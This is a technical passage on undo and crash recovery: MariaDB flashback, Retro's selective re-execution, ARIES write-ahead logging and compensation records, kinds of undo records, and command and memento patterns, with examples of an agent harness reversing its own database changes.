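Even with the right settings, flashback cannot reverse `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` or `ALTER`, which remove a table, empty it or change its structure. The server logs these commands as statements even in row format, so the log has no copy of the lost rows. `DELETE FROM contacts` and `TRUNCATE contacts` both leave the table empty, but flashback can restore the rows only if `DELETE` removed them.

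Flashback also removes good changes along with bad ones. In MariaDB's recommended procedure, an administrator finds the first unwanted change in the log and reverses everything from that point on, for the whole database or one table. Anyone who wants to keep the later changes has to make them again. The tool also holds the reversed changes in memory while it runs, so a long stretch of log requires a lot of memory.

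### Retro and selective re-execution

Restoring a backup and replaying a whole day of commands repeats much work that the unwanted command never affected. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system for Linux that reruns only the affected actions. It is meant for administrators who discover, perhaps days later, that someone has broken into a machine, and who want to remove the intruder's changes but keep everyone else's.

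Retro logs system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as reading or writing a file. It records each call's arguments and results, and which files and processes the call depended on or changed. It also relies on regular snapshots of the file system, for instance one a day. When a program deletes a file, Retro moves the file to a special directory, keeping its contents as a before-image.

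Kim and colleagues illustrate the repair with an intruder, Eve, who adds an account for herself to the machine's password file. The administrator, unaware of this, then adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. To remove Eve's account, Retro takes these steps:

1. It replaces Eve's write in the recorded history with a write of zero bytes.
2. It restores the password file from a snapshot.
3. It reruns the later changes to the file, including the addition of Alice.
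4. It checks whether programs that read the file would now get a different answer. Alice's login depended only on her own entry, so Retro repeats that lookup and, if the answer is the same, leaves the rest of her session alone.

The check in the last step avoids most of the repair work. In one attack, where an intruder had changed the administrator's password, Retro had to repair one process with the check and 430 without it.

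Commands that no longer make sense were also a problem in the example. The program that adds accounts gives each new user the next free number. Without Eve's account, Alice would get a different number, and Retro would have to rerun everything she had done. Kim and colleagues therefore made Retro try her original number first. An operator who replays `create_contact("Ann")` could likewise try 9002 first, if the log includes the call's result and the database lets the caller choose a number.

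Retro cannot take back what people outside the machine have already seen. If a user's screen would have shown something different, Retro emails the user the difference. If the machine would have sent different network traffic, Retro asks the administrator whether to ignore the difference, send the new traffic or resolve it by hand. Recorded traffic from encrypted logins is useless for replay because each connection negotiates new keys. In one test, the attacker had replaced the program that handles remote logins, and Retro asked the administrator to redo every affected session by hand. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system.

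Retro was tested on ten attacks: two recorded on a machine left open as bait, two designed to be difficult, and six from earlier research. It repaired six of the ten without help. In two more, it needed only confirmation that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the other two, a user had to redo some work by hand. The tests were small, with at most a few users' activity to preserve.

Recording slows the machine down. Retro added 35% to the running time of a website for submitting conference papers, with traffic modelled on the last half hour before a deadline, and would have produced about 4 GB of logs a day. It added 89 to 127% for programs that make system calls constantly, such as a compiler building the Linux kernel or a web server sending small files, and would have produced 100 to 150 GB a day. A spare processor core reduced the slowdown to almost nothing for the submission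 site and to 18–33% for the heavier workloads. A 2 TB disk would hold more than a year of logs from the submission site but only about two weeks from the heaviest workloads. Retro cannot undo an intrusion once it has deleted the logs from that time.

Repair can be fast. Undoing a small change to a log file took 0.3 seconds when the history contained little else, and 4.7 seconds when it was 10,000 times as long.

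Retro works on a single machine. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype that extends the method to several machines, which requires tracking dependencies between them and repairing the network connections. All of those machines have to take part in the recording and the repair. An agent's operator can seldom arrange that with another company's online service, because the operator cannot restore the company's old copy of the data or replay its other customers' commands.

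## How ARIES uses logged prior values to undo changes

To cancel one unfinished transaction while many others are running, databases usually write back its logged before-images, because restoring a backup and replaying the log would be slow. ARIES, the recovery method of Mohan and colleagues, does this in a way that survives a crash at any point, including during an undo.

### Why the log needs old values

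A database stores rows in pages, which are blocks of typically a few kilobytes. It changes a page in memory before writing it back to disk. If changed pages stayed in memory until their transactions committed, the disk would never contain uncommitted changes, so a crash would leave nothing to undo.

Different transactions can change rows on the same page at the same time. On a busy page, at least one transaction may always be unfinished, so a database that waited for them all to finish could never write the page to disk without pausing work on it. Mohan and colleagues therefore let the database write a page at any time, even with uncommitted changes on it. This policy is called "steal".

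ARIES also lets a transaction commit before its changed pages reach the disk. DeLeonardis explains in the course notes *Recovery* (2023) that writing all those pages at every commit would cause many unnecessary writes. After a crash, the disk may therefore contain changes from unfinished transactions and lack changes from committed ones. The log needs old values to undo the unfinished transactions' changes and new values to restore the missing committed ones. In his introduction to the paper by Mohan and colleagues for a collection of database readings, Peter Bailis notes that almost every commercial relational database follows both policies.

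IBM's earlier System R wrote a changed page to a new place on disk and kept the old page, called the shadow, until the next checkpoint. The shadow was in effect a before-image of a whole page. Mohan and colleagues list several drawbacks of this method, including extra disk space, slow checkpoints and the scattering of related data across the disk. ARIES instead overwrites the old page, so the old value then remains only in the log.

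### The write-ahead rule

Under the write-ahead rule, the undo part of a log record must be on stable storage before the changed page replaces the old one on disk. Stable storage survives a crash, for example by keeping identical copies on two disks. If the database wrote the page and lost power before saving the log record, the disk would contain the new phone number, "555-0199", and there might be no copy of the old one, "555-0100".

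Write-ahead logging requires the database to write the relevant part of the log to disk before it writes the changed page. Log records can collect in memory and be written in batches, so each change doesn't need its own disk write. At commit, the database must also write the commit record and the redo parts of all the transaction's records to stable storage. If the undo and redo parts of a change are too large for one record, the database logs the undo part first, because a crash between the two could otherwise leave recovery with a change that it can reapply but not reverse.

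To enforce the write-ahead rule, the database gives every log record a log sequence number (LSN). LSNs always increase, and an LSN is typically the record's address in the log. Each page also stores the LSN of the latest change made to it, called its page LSN. DeLeonardis expresses the rule as an inequality:

pageLSN ≤ flushedLSN

Here flushedLSN is the LSN of the last log record on disk. A page whose latest change has LSN 6 must stay in memory until flushedLSN is at least 6.

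A log record in ARIES has these main fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| LSN | The record's own number |
| Type | For example, an update or a compensation |
| TransID | The transaction that made the change |
| PrevLSN | The LSN of the same transaction's previous record |
| PageID | The page that changed |
| Data | What the database needs to undo and redo the change |
| UndoNxtLSN | The next record to undo (only in compensation log records) |

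The PrevLSN fields link a transaction's records into a chain. To roll back the transaction, the database follows the chain backwards from its latest record, skipping other transactions' records. Some systems of the time without this chain had to scan the whole log backwards. The data field needs only the values that changed, not the entire row, and it may describe an operation, such as "add 20", instead of giving the old and new values.

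### Two transactions and a crash

Suppose page 1 of the customer database holds contacts 7823 and 7824, and page 2 holds contacts 8500 and 8501. A colleague runs transaction T1 while an agent runs transaction T2. The sequence is adapted from *Aries Example*, a course handout.

| LSN | Transaction | PrevLSN | Page | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | none | 1 | 7824, credit: old 20, new 30 |
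| 2 | T2 | none | 1 | 7823, phone: old "555-0100", new "555-0199" |
| 3 | T2 | 2 | 2 | 8500, credit: old 50, new 70 |
| 4 | T1 | 1 | 2 | 8501, credit: old 5, new 15 |
| 5 | T1 | 4 | none | Commit |
| 6 | T2 | 3 | 1 | 7823, phone: old "555-0199", new "555-0142" |

Just after record 3, the database needs memory for other data, so it writes the log and then page 2 to disk. It never writes page 1. The power fails after record 6 has reached the disk, while T2 is still running.

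Of the four values now on disk, only contact 7823's phone number happens to be correct. Contact 8500 has a credit of 70 from the unfinished T2, while contacts 7824 and 8501 lack the new credits from the committed T1. When the database restarts, ARIES repairs the data in three passes over the log.

The first pass, **analysis**, reads the log forwards to find out which transactions were unfinished and which pages may be out of date on disk. To avoid starting at the beginning of the log, the database periodically writes a checkpoint listing the transactions in progress and the changed pages not yet on disk. It can do this without interrupting other work. The example has no checkpoint, so the pass starts at record 1. It finds that T1 committed, T2 did not, and T2's latest record is number 6.

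The second pass, **redo**, reapplies every logged change that is missing from the disk, including T2's. A change is missing if the page LSN on disk is lower than the record's LSN. Page 1 on disk has no changes yet, so the database reapplies records 1, 2 and 6. Page 2 has a page LSN of 3, so the database skips record 3 and reapplies record 4. The data is then as it was when the power failed.

The third pass, **undo**, reverses the changes of unfinished transactions, starting with the latest change. The database uses record 6 to set the phone number back to "555-0199", then record 3 to set contact 8500's credit back to 50, and then record 2 to set the phone number back to "555-0100". If several transactions were unfinished, the database would always undo the record with the highest LSN next, so it could reverse them all in one backward sweep of the log.

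| Data | On disk after the crash | After redo | After undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7824, credit | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 7823, phone | "555-0100" | "555-0142" | "555-0100" |
| 8500, credit | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 8501, credit | 5 | 15 | 15 |

In the handout's version, the last record had not reached the disk when the system crashed. This does no harm, because the write-ahead rule would have kept the matching change to page 1 off the disk too, so the crash would have erased both.

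The redo pass reapplies T2's changes even though the undo pass will reverse them. Mohan and colleagues call this repeating history, and they include it because the page LSN would otherwise be misleading. Suppose that page 2 had not reached the disk before the crash, and that record 3 contained "add 20" instead of the two values. If the redo pass skipped T2, it would reapply only record 4 and raise the page LSN to 4. The undo pass would then treat record 3's change as present, because 3 is lower than 4, and subtract 20 from a credit of 50 that had never been increased. DB2 skipped the changes of unfinished transactions at the time, but Mohan and colleagues point out that this worked only because DB2 locked whole pages, so two transactions could not have uncommitted changes on the same page.

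### Compensation log records and a second crash

Recovery can take a while, and the power may fail again before it finishes. *Lecture 10* (Lin, 2004) covers a crash in each pass. A crash during analysis is harmless because that pass doesn't change any data. After a crash during redo, the database starts over, and the page LSNs prevent it from applying a change twice. A crash during undo is harder to handle because the database has to determine which changes it has already reversed.

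ARIES therefore logs the undo too. For each change it reverses, it writes a compensation log record (CLR), which contains the value it wrote back and a pointer, UndoNxtLSN, to the next record to undo. The database copies that pointer from the PrevLSN of the record it has just undone. In the example, the undo pass writes three CLRs:

| LSN | Record undone | Value written back | Next record to undo |
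|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 7823, phone: "555-0199" | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 8500, credit: 50 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 7823, phone: "555-0100" | none |

ARIES never undoes a CLR, so a CLR doesn't need an old value. Mohan and colleagues estimate that a rollback therefore takes about half as much log space, on average, as the original changes. The CLRs in DeLeonardis's course notes do store an old value.

Now suppose the power fails a second time, just after record 8 has reached the disk. The database had written page 1 after record 7, so on disk that page has the phone number "555-0199" and a page LSN of 7. It had not written page 2 since the first crash, so contacts 8500 and 8501 still have credits of 70 and 5 there, and the page LSN is still 3. On the next restart, the three passes go as follows:

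1. Analysis finds that T2 is still unfinished and that its latest record is number 8.
2. Redo leaves page 1 alone, since its page LSN is already 7. On page 2, it reapplies record 4, which sets contact 8501's credit to 15, and then record 8, which sets contact 8500's credit to 50.
3. Undo starts at record 8. Because this is a CLR, the database does not reverse it but follows its pointer to record 2. It sets the phone number to "555-0100" and writes record 9.

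The final values are the same as with one crash. If the power failed a third time after record 9 had reached the disk, the database would reapply any missing changes and have nothing left to undo.

### What goes wrong without them

Without CLRs, the database could reverse the same change twice. Suppose again that record 3 contains "add 20". During the first recovery, the database subtracts 20 from contact 8500's credit, which brings it back to 50, and writes page 2 to disk. Then the power fails. Because the database did not log the subtraction, the page LSN is still 4. The next recovery cannot detect that record 3's change was already undone, so it subtracts another 20 and leaves a credit of 30.

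Lowering the page LSN after each undo would not solve this. If the database set the LSN back to 2, T1's record 4 would appear to be missing from page 2, although it is there. Mohan and colleagues note that this method works only if transactions lock at least a whole page.

Unlike subtracting, writing back an old value a second time has no further effect unless someone else has changed the data in between. Suppose transaction T2 changes a phone number from "555-0100" to "555-0199", reverses that change and releases its lock on the contact. A colleague then sets the number to "555-0177" and commits. If T2 later fails and the database reverses its change again, it overwrites the colleague's number with "555-0100".

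Several databases of the time logged their undo steps, but without the pointer. After a crash, IBM's IMS reversed all of a transaction's changes again, and DB2 reversed the CLRs as well. Mohan and colleagues compare them on a transaction with three changes, two of which the database had reversed before the crash. T2 is in the same position at the second crash.

| System | New records after the crash | Growth with repeated crashes, at worst |
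|---|---|---|
| ARIES | 1 | None |
| IMS | 3 | Linear |
| DB2 | 5 | Exponential |

DB2 wrote five records because it first reversed its two CLRs, which restored the two changes they had undone, and then reversed all three changes. If it crashed again before finishing, it had even more records to reverse. Mohan and colleagues write that repeated undo had caused severe problems for customers.

ARIES normally writes one compensation log record (CLR) for each change it reverses, no matter how often the database crashes. The database can therefore reserve enough log space to roll back every running transaction. IBM's database manager for OS/2 did this, which is useful on a small computer where the log could otherwise fill up during a rollback.

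### Rolling back part of a transaction

After an error, a transaction can undo just part of its work by rolling back to a savepoint. When the transaction sets a savepoint, the database records the LSN of the transaction's latest log record. To return to that point, the database follows the PrevLSN chain backwards, undoing each later change and writing a CLR for it. The transaction can then continue. DB2 sets a savepoint before every SQL statement that might change data. If a statement inserts 50 rows and the last one breaks a rule against duplicates, DB2 can remove the other 49 without undoing earlier statements.

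The pointers in the CLRs keep later rollbacks correct. In an example from Lin, a transaction makes changes 1 to 4, rolls back changes 4 and 3, and then makes changes 5 and 6. With an apostrophe for each CLR, the log reads:

1, 2, 3, 4, 4′, 3′, 5, 6

If the database now must undo the whole transaction, it reverses 6 and 5 and reaches 3′. Because 3′ points to 2, the database skips 3 and 4 and reverses only 2 and 1. Since ARIES never reverses the same change twice, it can release a lock as soon as it has reversed the transaction's first change to that piece of data. DB2 had to keep its locks after a partial rollback because a later rollback might reverse the same changes again.

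A CLR's pointer can also protect changes that should survive a rollback. For example, a transaction may enlarge a file to make room for new rows, and other transactions may start using the new space before the first one commits. Shrinking the file could then destroy their data. Once the file is larger, ARIES writes a dummy CLR that points to the transaction's last log record before the enlargement. A rollback then skips the enlargement and reverses the rest of the transaction. If the database crashes before logging the dummy CLR, recovery reverses the incomplete enlargement like any other change.

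### Rules for other undo logs

Most of the machinery in ARIES exists because pages and log records reach the disk at different times. An agent's harness that changes a customer database through tool calls does not manage pages, but three of the rules apply to it as well:

1. **Save before writing.** The harness has to read the old phone number and store it durably before it calls `set_phone`. If it crashes between the two steps, the log contains a before-image for a write that never took place. ARIES could check the page LSN to find out. A harness may have to read the current number instead.
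2. **Undo in reverse order.** T2 changed the same phone number twice, so restoring the old values from the earliest to the latest would leave "555-0199", a number that the agent itself had entered.
3. **Log the undo.** Suppose a harness has reversed 30 of 50 changes when it crashes. It needs a record of those 30 so that it can continue with the next one. If it starts again from the latest change, it may overwrite corrections that people have made in the meantime.

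ARIES guarantees that it can remove all of a transaction's changes only until the transaction commits. After that, the old values may stay in the log for some time, but none of the three passes uses them to reverse the transaction.

ARIES does not log all old data. When a transaction drops a table, ARIES waits to erase the file until the transaction is certain to commit, which avoids logging the table's entire contents. Until then, cancelling the drop requires no before-image because the file still exists. Once the database has erased the file, the log has no copy of the rows.

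The old values still in the log are also less safe to restore after the commit. While T2 is running, its lock normally prevents anyone else from changing contact 7823's phone number, so the old number is still correct to restore. The commit releases the lock. If someone discovers the agent's mistake a day later, a colleague may already have entered a new number, and writing back "555-0100" would erase it.

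## Physical, logical and physiological undo records

Locks keep an old value safe to restore until the transaction ends, but they cause delays when many transactions need the same data. For example, every deposit at a bank branch changes the branch's total balance. If each transaction locked the total until it finished, deposits would have to go through one at a time.

An undo record can avoid this by describing an operation that cancels the change. Mohan and colleagues contrast storing a field's values before and after the change with storing an operation, such as "add 5 to field 3 of record 15". ARIES supports both. Undo records come in three forms:

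| Form | What the record contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Old values for a stated storage location | Page 1, bytes 300 to 303: 100 |
| Logical | An inverse operation on a named item, wherever the item is now stored | Account 7823: subtract 20 |
| Physiological | A page's number and an operation inside that page | Page 1, row 7: subtract 20 |

"Physiological" is a blend of "physical" and "logical". *A Survey of B-Tree Logging and Recovery Techniques* (Graefe, 2012) quotes the definition from Gray and Reuter's textbook *Transaction Processing* (1993): "physical to a page, logical within a page".

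### Two additions to one balance

Suppose an account has a balance of 100 and no cap. Transaction T1 adds 20, and transaction T2 adds 30 before T1 has finished.

| Step | Balance | Physical undo record | Logical undo record |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 adds 20 | 120 | Balance: 100 | Subtract 20 |
| T2 adds 30 | 150 | Balance: 120 | Subtract 30 |

Suppose T1 adds 20 to a balance of 100, T2 then adds 30 and commits, and T1 fails. If the database restores T1's before-image, the balance returns to 100 and T2's committed update is lost. If the database subtracts 20 instead, the balance is 130, which is what T2 alone would have produced.

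If both transactions fail, the physical records restore the original balance only when applied in reverse order, first 120 and then 100. The other order leaves a balance of 120, which still includes T1's 20. The logical records give 100 in either order.

A database that uses physical records must therefore keep T2 away from the balance until T1 finishes. With logical records, it can use a lock that allows other additions and subtractions but not overwrites. Overwrites must be blocked because if T2 had set the balance to 200, undoing T1 by subtracting 20 would have left 180 instead of 200.

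Undoing a change can also violate a limit on the balance. Suppose the account starts at 0, T1 adds 20 and T2 withdraws 15. Undoing T1 would then bring the balance to −15, which the bank may not allow.

Mohan and colleagues note that the log for an addition needs only the type of operation and the amount, not a before-image. But undoing a deletion means inserting the row again, so a logical undo record has to include the deleted row or identify where a copy is stored.

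### States and transitions

Haerder and Reuter's *Principles of Recovery* (1983) classifies log data in two ways. A log can describe the stored bits or the operations that changed them, and it can record a state of the data or the transition between two states.

| | State | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Before-images and after-images | Differences between the old and new bits |
| Logical | (none given) | Statements that insert, update or delete rows |

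The differences in the upper right cell are computed with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and a 0 elsewhere. XORing the difference with the old bits gives the new ones, and XORing it with the new bits gives the old ones, so a single log entry replaces both the before-image and the after-image. A change usually affects only a small part of a page, so the difference is mostly zeros and compresses well.

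This kind of difference can't replace subtraction in the balance example. In binary, 100 is 01100100 and 120 is 01111000, so T1's difference is 00011100. Applying it to 120 correctly gives 100. But after T2's addition the balance is 150, or 10010110, and applying T1's difference gives 10001010, which is 138.

Haerder and Reuter class the log of IBM's System R as logical, even though its entries contain before-images. Each entry gives a row's identifier, old value and new value. The old value is null for an insertion, and the new value is null for a deletion. The log is logical because each entry refers to a row by its identifier, and the database determines which pages and index entries to change.

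Haerder and Reuter warn that preparing inverse statements can take a great deal of work in network databases, where the links between records also carry information. The inverse of a deletion would have to restore those links as well as the record.

### A key that moves to another page

Databases find rows through indexes, which are often B-trees. A B-tree stores sorted keys in pages called leaves, and the pages above them direct each search to the right leaf. When a leaf is full, the database splits it by moving some of its keys to a new page.

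Mohan and colleagues describe a key that one transaction inserts on page 10 and another moves to page 20. Suppose a leaf has room for four keys, and page 10 contains 12, 25 and 31. T1 inserts 40. T2 then inserts 18, which splits the page and moves 40 to page 20, and commits. When T1 fails, the database has to remove 40 from page 20.

| | Page 10 | Page 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Before T1 | 12, 25, 31 | |
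| After T1 inserts 40 | 12, 25, 31, 40 | |
| After T2 inserts 18 | 12, 18, 25 | 31, 40 |
| After restoring page 10's before-image | 12, 25, 31 | 31, 40 |
| After finding and removing 40 | 12, 18, 25 | 31 |

Restoring the before-image of page 10 would lose T2's key, duplicate 31 and leave 40 in the index. A physiological undo record, "page 10: remove 40", would also fail because 40 is no longer on that page. A logical undo searches the tree from the root, finds 40 on page 20 and removes it there.

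The logical undo leaves the two pages separate. Graefe explains that an undo only has to restore the database's logical contents, and a split changes how the database stores the keys but not which keys it contains.

If the database could undo changes only on their original pages, T2 would have to wait for T1 to finish before moving its key. Such delays could affect many transactions, since a single leaf typically has entries for rows on hundreds of other pages.

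### Why ARIES redoes by page and undoes by key

During recovery, ARIES redoes changes on the pages named in the log but undoes them logically where necessary. University of Washington lecture slides explain that this is because redo repeats all operations in order, while undo reverses only some of them. When redo reaches T1's insertion, T2's split has not yet happened in the repeated history, so 40 belongs on page 10. When undo reaches the same insertion, the split has already happened and T2's changes have to stay.

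Redo also has to work while the index is damaged. Suppose the power failed after the database had written page 10 to disk but before it had written page 20 or the page above them. On disk, page 10 contains 12, 18 and 25, and nothing refers to page 20. A search for 40 would end at page 10 without finding it. Redo can repair the tree without searching it, using the log to fill page 20 with 31 and 40 and to add the missing reference to the page above. The tree is then intact, so undo can search it.

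Haerder and Reuter called a database's state after a crash "chaotic" if the database overwrites pages in place. They concluded that logical logging was suitable only for databases that bring whole sets of changed pages into effect at once, for instance by keeping the old pages until the new ones are complete. ARIES can overwrite pages in place and still undo changes logically because it repairs the pages first.

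Redoing by page is faster, and it allows the database to recover each page separately. System R derived index changes from the logged row changes instead of logging them separately. This saved log space, but during recovery the database had to search the index again for each change, and it had to recover the index and the table together.

When the database removes 40 from page 20, it writes a compensation log record that names page 20. If the power fails again, redo can repeat the removal there without a search.

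A logical undo can't proceed if it needs a page that the database can't read. Sudarshan's *ARIES Recovery Algorithm* explains that when part of a disk fails, the database can still log the old values for a physical undo immediately and write them to the page once it is available again. A transaction that needs a logical undo there has to wait, although others can continue.

### Old values during an operation, an inverse afterwards

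Some operations need physical undo while they are running and logical undo once they finish. Wu's *Transaction Management Part II* gives the example of inserting a row into a table whose header page points to the first free slot. Every insertion changes the pointer, so the database locks the header only during the insertion rather than until the commit.

Suppose slots 1, 2 and 3 are free, the header points to slot 1, and each slot points to the next. T1 puts row A in slot 1, and the header now points to slot 2. T2 puts row B in slot 2, and the header now points to slot 3. If T1 fails and the database restores T1's before-images, the header points to slot 1 again, and slot 1 points to slot 2 as the next free slot. But slot 2 contains B, so a later insertion may overwrite it. The database should instead delete A as it would any other row. The header then points to slot 1, and slot 1 points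 to slot 3.

If T1 had failed partway through its insertion, restoring the old values would have been safe, because the lock would still have kept T2 away from the header. An ordinary deletion might not have worked on a half-inserted row. Wu's method therefore logs the old value for each step of the insertion and, when the insertion is complete, adds an end record with the inverse, "delete A". To undo the insertion, the database runs the inverse if there is an end record and restores the old values if there isn't.

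If a crash interrupts the inverse itself, the database uses the logged old values to reverse the steps the inverse had completed, then runs the inverse again from the beginning. Once the inverse is complete, the database logs that too, so that it never repeats the deletion, because slot 1 might by then contain another transaction's row.

### Moving rows within a page

Clifton (2021), in *Failure and Recovery*, considers a page where deleting one row makes the database move the others to fill the gap. Suppose the page holds 80 rows of 100 bytes, and a transaction deletes the first one. The other 79 rows all move, so a physical record of the old and new bytes could take about 16,000 bytes. A physiological record needs little more than 100 bytes, because it contains only a description of the deletion and the deleted row's 100 bytes, which are kept in case of an undo.

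In Graefe's description, a physiological record refers to a row by its slot number, and a small table on the page lists where each slot's row begins. The database can therefore move rows within the page to gather free space without logging the move or invalidating earlier log records. With physical logging, it would have to log the complete page. In an index, the key can replace the slot number.

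Physiological records are unsafe to apply twice, so the database has to check the page LSN before it redoes one. They also need a complete page. If the power fails while the disk is writing a page, the page may be left half new and half old, and an instruction such as "delete the first row" then has no definite meaning. Clifton notes that checksums can detect such pages, which recovery then treats like a disk failure.

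Undoing a deletion can also fail for lack of space if another transaction has filled the gap. Graefe describes a common solution called ghost records. The database deletes a row by changing a bit to mark it as invalid, and the row keeps its place on the page at least until the transaction commits. To undo the deletion, the database changes the bit back. The log doesn't need a before-image because the row is still on the page.

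### Comparing the three forms

| | Physical | Physiological | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | All the bytes that changed, or whole pages | One operation per page, plus any data it destroyed | One operation, which may cover several pages, plus any data it destroyed |
| Safe to repeat | Yes, if nobody has written there since | Only with a check such as the page LSN | Usually not, so the database must log completed undos |
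| What others may do before the undo | Change other bytes | Also move the item within its page | Also move it to another page |
| What the undo needs | The same location | A complete page, with the item still on it | A working index or other means of finding the item |

Two transactions can both add to one balance if the physiological or logical undo record contains an operation such as "subtract 20". No type of undo record allows this if it contains the old value instead.

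Haerder and Reuter roughly estimate the overhead of each kind of logging, mainly in disk reads and writes. Logging the whole page as it was before and after each change adds a lot of overhead in normal operation but little in recovery. Logging only the changed entries adds little in either. Logical logging adds the least in normal operation but more in recovery, because the database has to rerun some statements. According to Graefe, physiological logging was the preferred method in modern databases by 2012.

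### Other meanings of "logical"

The term "logical log" can also refer to a stream of row changes for other databases, so a product with one does not necessarily store logical undo records. PostgreSQL's logical replication, for example, describes changes to rows instead of pages, so the receiving database can arrange its own pages differently. In Georgia Tech course slides, "logical logging" means recording the `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `INSERT` statements themselves, which is a command log.

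For the change to contact 7823's phone number, these logs would contain the following:

| "Logical" record | Entry | Contains the old number |
|---|---|---|
| Logical undo record | Contact 7823: set phone to "555-0100" | Yes |
| System R log entry | Contact 7823: old "555-0100", new "555-0199" | Yes |
| Row-change stream | Contact 7823: phone is now "555-0199" | Only if the database includes old values |
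| Statement log | `UPDATE contacts SET phone = '555-0199' WHERE id = 7823` | No |

"Physical" is ambiguous too. The Georgia Tech slides compare physical logging to the output of `git diff`, which shows only changed lines and some context. HCL Software's *Database server activity that is physically logged* describes a database server whose physical log contains before-images of whole pages. If a page changes several times between checkpoints, the server typically logs only the first before-image, which can restore the page to its state at the checkpoint but not to any state in between.

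### Files, fields and tool calls

An agent's harness usually works with files and online services and cannot access the storage pages underneath. Its undo records still have much the same strengths and weaknesses as a database's.

**Saved files.** A saved copy of a file resembles a physical undo record whose location is the file's path. Suppose an agent deletes a paragraph from `report.txt`, and a colleague then corrects a date elsewhere in the file. Restoring the copy brings back the paragraph but also the wrong date. If the colleague has renamed the file `final.txt`, restoring the copy creates a new `report.txt` and leaves the paragraph missing from `final.txt`, much as restoring page 10 left the unwanted key on page 20.

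A reversed patch is closer to a physiological record. It names the file and describes which lines to put back and where. It can restore the paragraph without changing the colleague's date, but it may fail if someone has renamed the file or edited the neighbouring lines.

An undo record can hold a field's old value, such as "contact 7823, phone: '555-0100'". This kind of record seems to belong in the cell that Haerder and Reuter left empty, because it stores a state but identifies the item logically. The service can find the contact even if its storage location has changed, and restoring the phone number leaves the contact's other fields alone. But if a colleague has since corrected the phone number, the undo erases the correction.

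**Inverse tool calls.** If the tool accepts negative amounts, `add_credit(7823, -20)` is a logical undo record for adding 20. Running it preserves any credit others have added since, as long as the cap of 100 did not affect any of the additions. But if the reply is lost, a retry may subtract another 20. Reading the credit before retrying may not show whether the first call worked, because other people may also be changing it. The harness can retry safely if the service accepts a unique number with each request and ignores repeated numbers.

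The inverse of an overwrite doesn't protect later writes in this way. `set_phone(7823, "555-0100")` is also an inverse tool call, but its argument is a before-image, so it erases a colleague's correction just as writing back the old field value would. In *CoAgent*, the inverse of `kubectl apply` applies the earlier configuration and has the same weakness. In a harness, a logical undo record therefore preserves other people's changes to the same field only when the tool adjusts the current value, as `add_credit` does, instead of replacing it.

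## Command objects and mementos in application undo

Programmers who build undo into text editors and drawing programs also choose between recording old values and recording inverse operations. They often describe the choice using two design patterns, command and memento, from the book *Design Patterns* (1994) by Gamma, Helm, Johnson and Vlissides. A design pattern is a reusable way of arranging a program's objects, each of which combines data with the procedures that work on it.

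### The two patterns

A command object represents one request, such as "delete this paragraph". It has a procedure that carries out the request and, if the program supports undo, a second one that reverses it. The pattern has four main roles:

| Role | In a text editor |
|---|---|
| Command | The object for one deletion |
| Client | The code that creates the command and gives it its target |
| Invoker | The menu item that triggers the command |
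| Receiver | The document that changes |

Vlissides and Helm (1999), in *Compounding COMMAND*, explain that all commands share an interface, so the invoker can run any command without code specific to the work it does. The same undo function can therefore serve every command. The program keeps a history list of executed commands, and undo runs the reversing procedure of the latest one. Vlissides and Helm also combine commands into macros, such as one that adds a customer and then an order for that customer. To undo a macro, the program reverses its commands from last to first.

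A memento is an object that holds a saved copy of another object's state. Only that other object, called the originator, can create the memento, read it or restore from it. A caretaker, such as the history list, stores the memento but cannot access its contents. An editor can therefore save private data, such as the cursor position, without exposing it to the rest of the program.

*Design Patterns* gives the example of a drawing program in which a line connects two rectangles. When the user moves one rectangle, a constraint solver adjusts the line. Moving the rectangle back by the same distance may not return everything to its old position, because the connection may have slack. The move command in the book's sample code therefore stores the distance and a memento of the solver's state, and uses both to undo the move.

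### "Replace All"

A command that destroys data needs the prior state to undo itself. This makes it misleading to summarise the command and memento patterns as alternatives, with commands storing inverses and mementos storing state, as programmers often do. *Undo*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, lists them as two such options.

In *Software Design Patterns*, Mitsch gives "Replace All" as a command that is hard to reverse. If a document reads "The dog chased the cat" and the user replaces every "cat" with "dog", it becomes "The dog chased the dog". Replacing every "dog" with "cat" would then give "The cat chased the cat" instead of the original sentence.

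A command that replaces every "cat" with "dog" does not meet the invertibility condition, because its arguments don't record which instances of "dog" were already there. A sentence that now contains two instances of "dog" could have had four earlier versions, and a document with n instances could have had 2ⁿ. To make the change reversible, the command object can save either the old document or a list of the positions where it replaced a word.

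*Command Pattern* (Minka, 2005) gives the general rule that a command must store whatever information it destroys, such as the old value of a variable or the text of a deleted word. In sample code from the University of Waterloo's *Undo-Redo*, the undo procedure for adding 1 to an account balance subtracts 1. The command that resets the balance to zero first saves the old balance so that its undo procedure can restore it.

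The Waterloo slides also describe a paint program that undoes a black brushstroke by erasing the same points. If the stroke crossed an older drawing, erasing it leaves a gap in that drawing. One remedy in the slides is for destructive commands to store the previous state, which makes the stored state a memento. In SourceMaking's *Memento Design Pattern*, a command represents a request, a memento represents a state, and a command can use a memento for undo.

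A command that stores prior state needs a separate object for each execution. If a menu item reused one command object for every deletion, the second deletion would overwrite the saved text of the first.

### Backward and forward undo

Backward undo starts from the current state and runs inverse steps, while forward undo starts from a saved earlier state and recomputes the state without the last step. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and the user adds 1 four times. To undo the last addition, backward undo subtracts 1 from 4 to get 3, and forward undo goes back to 0 and adds 1 three times to get the same result.

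Forward undo can reverse "Replace All" without storing any positions, because it reruns only the commands that came before the replacement. It is a smaller-scale version of the restore-and-replay method used in databases, so the commands must likewise produce the same results each time. In the Waterloo version, saving the document makes the current state the new base, so the user can't undo anything from before the save.

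*Reflections on Undo* describes an influential model of this kind, by Archer, Conway and Schneider, that keeps three lists. The user history contains everything the user did, the active script contains the commands that produce the current state, and the pending script contains the commands that undo has removed and redo could restore. Minka points out that if a program logs every command, its current state is only a stored result that it could recompute from the log.

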